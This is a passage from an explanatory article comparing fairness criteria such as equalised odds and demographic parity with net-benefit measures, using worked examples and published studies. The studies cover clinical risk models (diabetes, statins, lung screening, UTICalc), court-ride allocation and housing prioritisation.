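The last fraction is the odds at the threshold t. It equals (w_00 - w_10) / (w_11 - w_01), the harm of needless treatment divided by the gain from necessary treatment, so t is the break-even probability p* from earlier. A policy of treating nobody scores 0.

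Suppose t is 20%, which makes the odds 0.25. Two groups have 1,000 patients each, and the model has a true positive rate of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.2 in both. In group A 100 people are ill, compared with 300 in group B:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Ill and treated | 80 | 240 |
| Healthy and treated | 180 | 140 |
| Net benefit | 0.035 | 0.205 |

Equalised odds holds, but group B's net benefit is almost six times group A's. Group B gains more from treatment because more of its members are ill, so its larger net benefit does not make it better off.

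Benitez-Aurioles, Joules and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit*, point out that net benefit leaves out the disease rate π. This does no harm when comparing models for the same group, but it misleads when comparing groups. They therefore put the rate back:

subgroup net benefit = 1 - π + λ × net benefit

The term 1 - π is the share of the group without the disease, and λ is the effectiveness of treatment, from 0 (useless) to 1 (a complete cure). If λ is 0.5, group A's benefit rises from 0.90 without treatment to 0.918 with it, and group B's from 0.70 to 0.803. Group B gains more from the model but remains worse off.

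They tested the measure on UK Biobank, a research database. One model used records of 477,558 people to predict who would develop type 2 diabetes within five years, so that doctors could offer them a diet and exercise programme. With a threshold of 15% and a λ of 0.58, the subgroup net benefit per 10,000 people was:

| | White | Other | Black | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody treated | 9,801 | 9,679 | 9,572 | 9,380 |
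| Model that uses ethnicity | 9,808 | 9,690 | 9,597 | 9,435 |

Every group gained, and the gap between white and Asian people shrank from 421 to 373. Offering the programme to a random 5% of people would also have narrowed this gap, by a reported 25, but only by harming both groups. (The formula gives about 14, and the published figure seems to leave out λ.) Random selection satisfies both demographic parity and equalised odds, so it ranks above the model on those criteria, even though every group's measured benefit is higher under the model.

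A second model selected people for lung cancer scans. If only 3% of people could have a scan, choosing different cutoffs for the most deprived fifth and everyone else could change the benefit to that fifth by 4.2 per 10,000 and the overall benefit by 0.8. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues call the overall difference very small. But even with no limit on scans, screening added less than 3 per 10,000 overall, so 0.8 is a considerable part of the programme's benefit. Both studies are calculations from past records, and no clinic used the models.

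### Fairness penalties in heart-disease prediction

Pfohl, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Net benefit, calibration, threshold selection, and training objectives for algorithmic fairness*, asked whether training a model to satisfy equalised odds benefits patients. They used US insurance claims from 2007 to 2019 to predict the ten-year risk of a heart attack, stroke or fatal heart disease in patients aged 40 to 75 who had not taken statins, which lower cholesterol. They assumed that statins reduce this risk by 27.5% and used the guideline thresholds of 7.5% and 20%. Under this assumption, a treated patient's net gain is 0.275 × (risk - threshold). With a threshold of 7.5%, a patient whose risk is 15% gains the equivalent of a 2.1-percentage-point reduction in risk.

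The models were trained with penalties for differences in error rates between racial and ethnic groups. Strong penalties made the error rates nearly equal but clearly reduced net benefit for every group at both thresholds. Mild penalties changed net benefit little. The strongly penalised models therefore score better on equalised odds, even though they benefit every group less.

Most of the loss came from poor calibration. Strong penalties pushed predictions towards the average, so a predicted risk of 7.5% no longer meant a real risk of 7.5%. Adjusting the cutoffs recovered most of the lost benefit but also brought back the unequal error rates.

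Equalizing true positive rates can reduce net benefit, as an invented example shows. Suppose every patient has a risk of either 5% or 15%, and that 20% of group A and 60% of group B have the higher risk. With a treatment threshold of 7.5%, the best policy for both groups is to give statins only to the high-risk patients. This reaches 43% of the people in group A who will fall ill and 82% of those in group B. To raise group A's true positive rate to group B's, doctors would also have to treat about two thirds of group A's low-risk patients, which would reduce the group's net benefit from 16.2 to 1.5 per 1,000 patients. Lowering group B's rate to match group A's would instead mean withholding statins from almost half of group B's high-risk patients, which would reduce that group's net benefit from 48.6 to 25.5.

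Pfohl and colleagues also tried training a separate model for each group and training to improve predictions for the group that had the worst ones. After they adjusted the cutoffs for calibration, neither method gave any group more net benefit than ordinary training on everyone's data. The result depends on the assumptions that records of illness are equally reliable for all groups, that treatment at a given risk is worth the same to everyone, and that there are enough statins. It also doesn't show that a calibrated model is fair, because it can still predict poorly for one group.

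### How much does including race help patients?

Including race can make predictions of disease more accurate, but critics worry that it encourages doctors to treat race as biology. Coots, Saghafian and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Considering the Value of Race and Ethnicity*, measured how much patients would gain from it. They took established models that include race and removed it by averaging each person's predictions over the racial groups, weighted by how common each group is among people with the same other risk factors. They then compared the two sets of predictions using US health survey data and a lung-screening trial:

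| | Heart disease | Breast cancer | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 7.5% | 1.67% | 2% |
| Same recommendation with and without race | 98% | 97% | 95% |
| Net benefit without race, per 10,000 | 388 | 11 | 158 |
| Extra net benefit with race, per 10,000 | 2.0 | 0.49 | 1.76 |

The predictions without race were badly calibrated and, for example, underestimated Black patients' risk of heart disease and lung cancer. Yet no racial group gained more than 17 per 10,000 from including race. Most people's risks are far enough from the treatment threshold that the recommendation stays the same, and people close to the threshold have little to gain or lose. If the threshold for statins is 7.5%, a patient with a 9% risk of heart disease who misses out on them because the model predicts 7% loses only 0.09 - 0.075 = 0.015 units.

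This changes when treatment is scarce. If only people with a predicted risk above 12% could have statins, a patient with a real risk of 14% who missed out would lose 0.065 units of benefit. Using race would then raise the benefit to Black patients by about 80 units per 10,000, from 533.

The study assumes that the models with race are correct, so including race cannot reduce benefit when the threshold is at the break-even point. The informative result is that the gain is so small. The models with race do better here on both calibration and net benefit, but the choice looks far more important when judged by calibration.

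Including race or ethnicity brings a larger gain in some settings. *Reevaluating the Role of Race and Ethnicity in Diabetes Screening* (Coots, Saghafian and colleagues, 2023), an earlier US study, found that including race was worth about $7.70 per Asian American if a screening test costs $100, compared with $1.60 per white American and a few cents per Black or Hispanic American. The gain for Asian Americans equals about 11 per 10,000 in units of net benefit. In the UK diabetes study, the gain for Asian people from including ethnicity was at least three times as large. One likely reason is that the risk threshold was 15% in the UK study and 1.5% in the US study. If a model underestimates risk by half, a patient it wrongly leaves just below the threshold has a real risk of almost 30% in the UK study and almost 3% in the US study, so the mistake does much more harm in the UK study.

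Other clinical studies report benefit by group using standardised net benefit, which divides net benefit by the disease rate so that a perfect model scores 1. Like relative welfare, it hides differences in how much illness each group has. *Quantifying the utility of type 2 diabetes polygenic risk score* (2026) added a genetic score to a diabetes model. At a threshold of 10%, this improved standardised net benefit by 1.6% for African Americans and 6.2% for European Americans. At 30%, the improvements were 15.7% and 5.4%, so the group that gained more depended on the threshold. In *Evaluating the impact of data biases on algorithmic fairness and clinical utility* (2025), a model of prolonged opioid use was useful over a narrower range of thresholds for patients who had taken opioids before.

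### A calculator for urinary infections

UTICalc helps doctors decide whether a young child with a fever needs a catheter to test for a urinary infection. In 2022, its developers replaced race with the child's history of infections and the duration of the fever. In *A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models*, Anderson, Shaikh and colleagues (2026) compared the versions with and without race. The gap in true positive rates between Black and other children fell from 44 to 14 percentage points, a large improvement in equal opportunity. But they found no significant improvement in the gap between groups in expected utility, which they calculated from each child's likely medical bills.

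The evidence for this difference between the two measures is weak. The utility gap halved, from 0.015 to 0.007 on a scale from 0 to 1. The reported p-values, which give the probability of so large a change arising by chance, are inconsistent with the standard deviations. The change in the utility gap is three standard deviations from zero but has a p-value of 0.44, while the change in true positive rates is two standard deviations from zero and has a p-value below 0.0001. The test data also included just 112 Black children. If 7% of them had an infection, the usual rate among feverish children in emergency departments, their true positive rate would depend on about eight cases.

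Black children had the higher expected utility under both versions, according to the paper's formula. This may reflect the method, which uses each version's own risk estimates. A model that underestimates a group's risk of infection makes that group look better off. The bills also leave out pain and lasting harm unless these lead to more treatment. UTICalc is in real use, but the benefits in this study were calculated, not observed.

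### Rides to court

In their court-ride study, Chohlas-Wood and colleagues estimated the benefit of a ride from 22,283 of the California public defender's cases. They used records from 2017 and 2018 to predict each client's chance of attending court in 2019 without help. They assumed that everyone with a ride would attend, so the estimated benefit of a ride is the client's chance of missing court without one. This estimate is probably too high, since people also miss court for reasons other than transport.

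In a survey, 136 Americans considered an imaginary place where Black residents live farther from the courthouse than white residents, so rides for Black residents cost more. Most participants would accept more missed court dates in return for more rides for Black clients. On average, both Democrats and Republicans gave about half the rides to Black clients, but opinions varied widely within each party.

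The researchers chose the weight on equal spending themselves, rather than letting these answers determine the policy, and described it as a mild preference. They simulated a programme that learns which clients benefit most as it runs, with an average of $5 to spend per client. With the learning method that favours options that might turn out well, the weight raised average spending on Vietnamese clients from $1.64 to $2.79. The office did not implement the policy.

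Even equal spending would not mean equal benefit. If a ride costs $25 for a typical white client and $50 for a typical Vietnamese client, equal spending buys Vietnamese clients half as many rides per person. A policymaker who cares about court attendance should apply the penalty to attendance or rides rather than to spending.

In a separate invented example, all rides cost the same but help one group less on average. For a policymaker with a moderate preference for equality, maximising attendance gives that group too few rides, while demographic parity lowers attendance too much. Equal false negative rates also fail to produce the balance this policymaker prefers. The researchers assumed this preference, so the example shows that the criteria can conflict with a policymaker's aims, but not that they conflict with the public's.

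### Who gets housing first?

*The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms* (Moon and Guha, 2026) compares two ways to allocate scarce housing, using shelter records from a large North American city. Under strict priority, families get places before any single adults do. Under weighted priority, families get 70% of places and single adults get 30%. These are simplified calculations, not policies the city used.

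Refugee claimants are more likely than others in the shelters to belong to families, so both rules favour them. When there is housing for 5% of people, strict priority houses 5.5% of refugee claimants and 4.4% of others. The difference is only about one percentage point, but it gives refugee claimants a 26% better chance of being housed. Weighted priority reduces this advantage to 13%.

Moon and Guha count who gets housing, as demographic parity does, but not how much each person benefits from it. Suppose a place is worth twice as much to a member of a family as to a single adult. Weighted priority houses more people who are not refugee claimants than strict priority does, but their average benefit would fall from about 0.09 to 0.08 because fewer of the places would go to families. By this measure, strict priority is better for both groups, even though it makes their chances of housing less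 equal. Weighted priority is better for people who are not refugee claimants only if a place is worth less than about 1.2 times as much to a family member as to a single adult.
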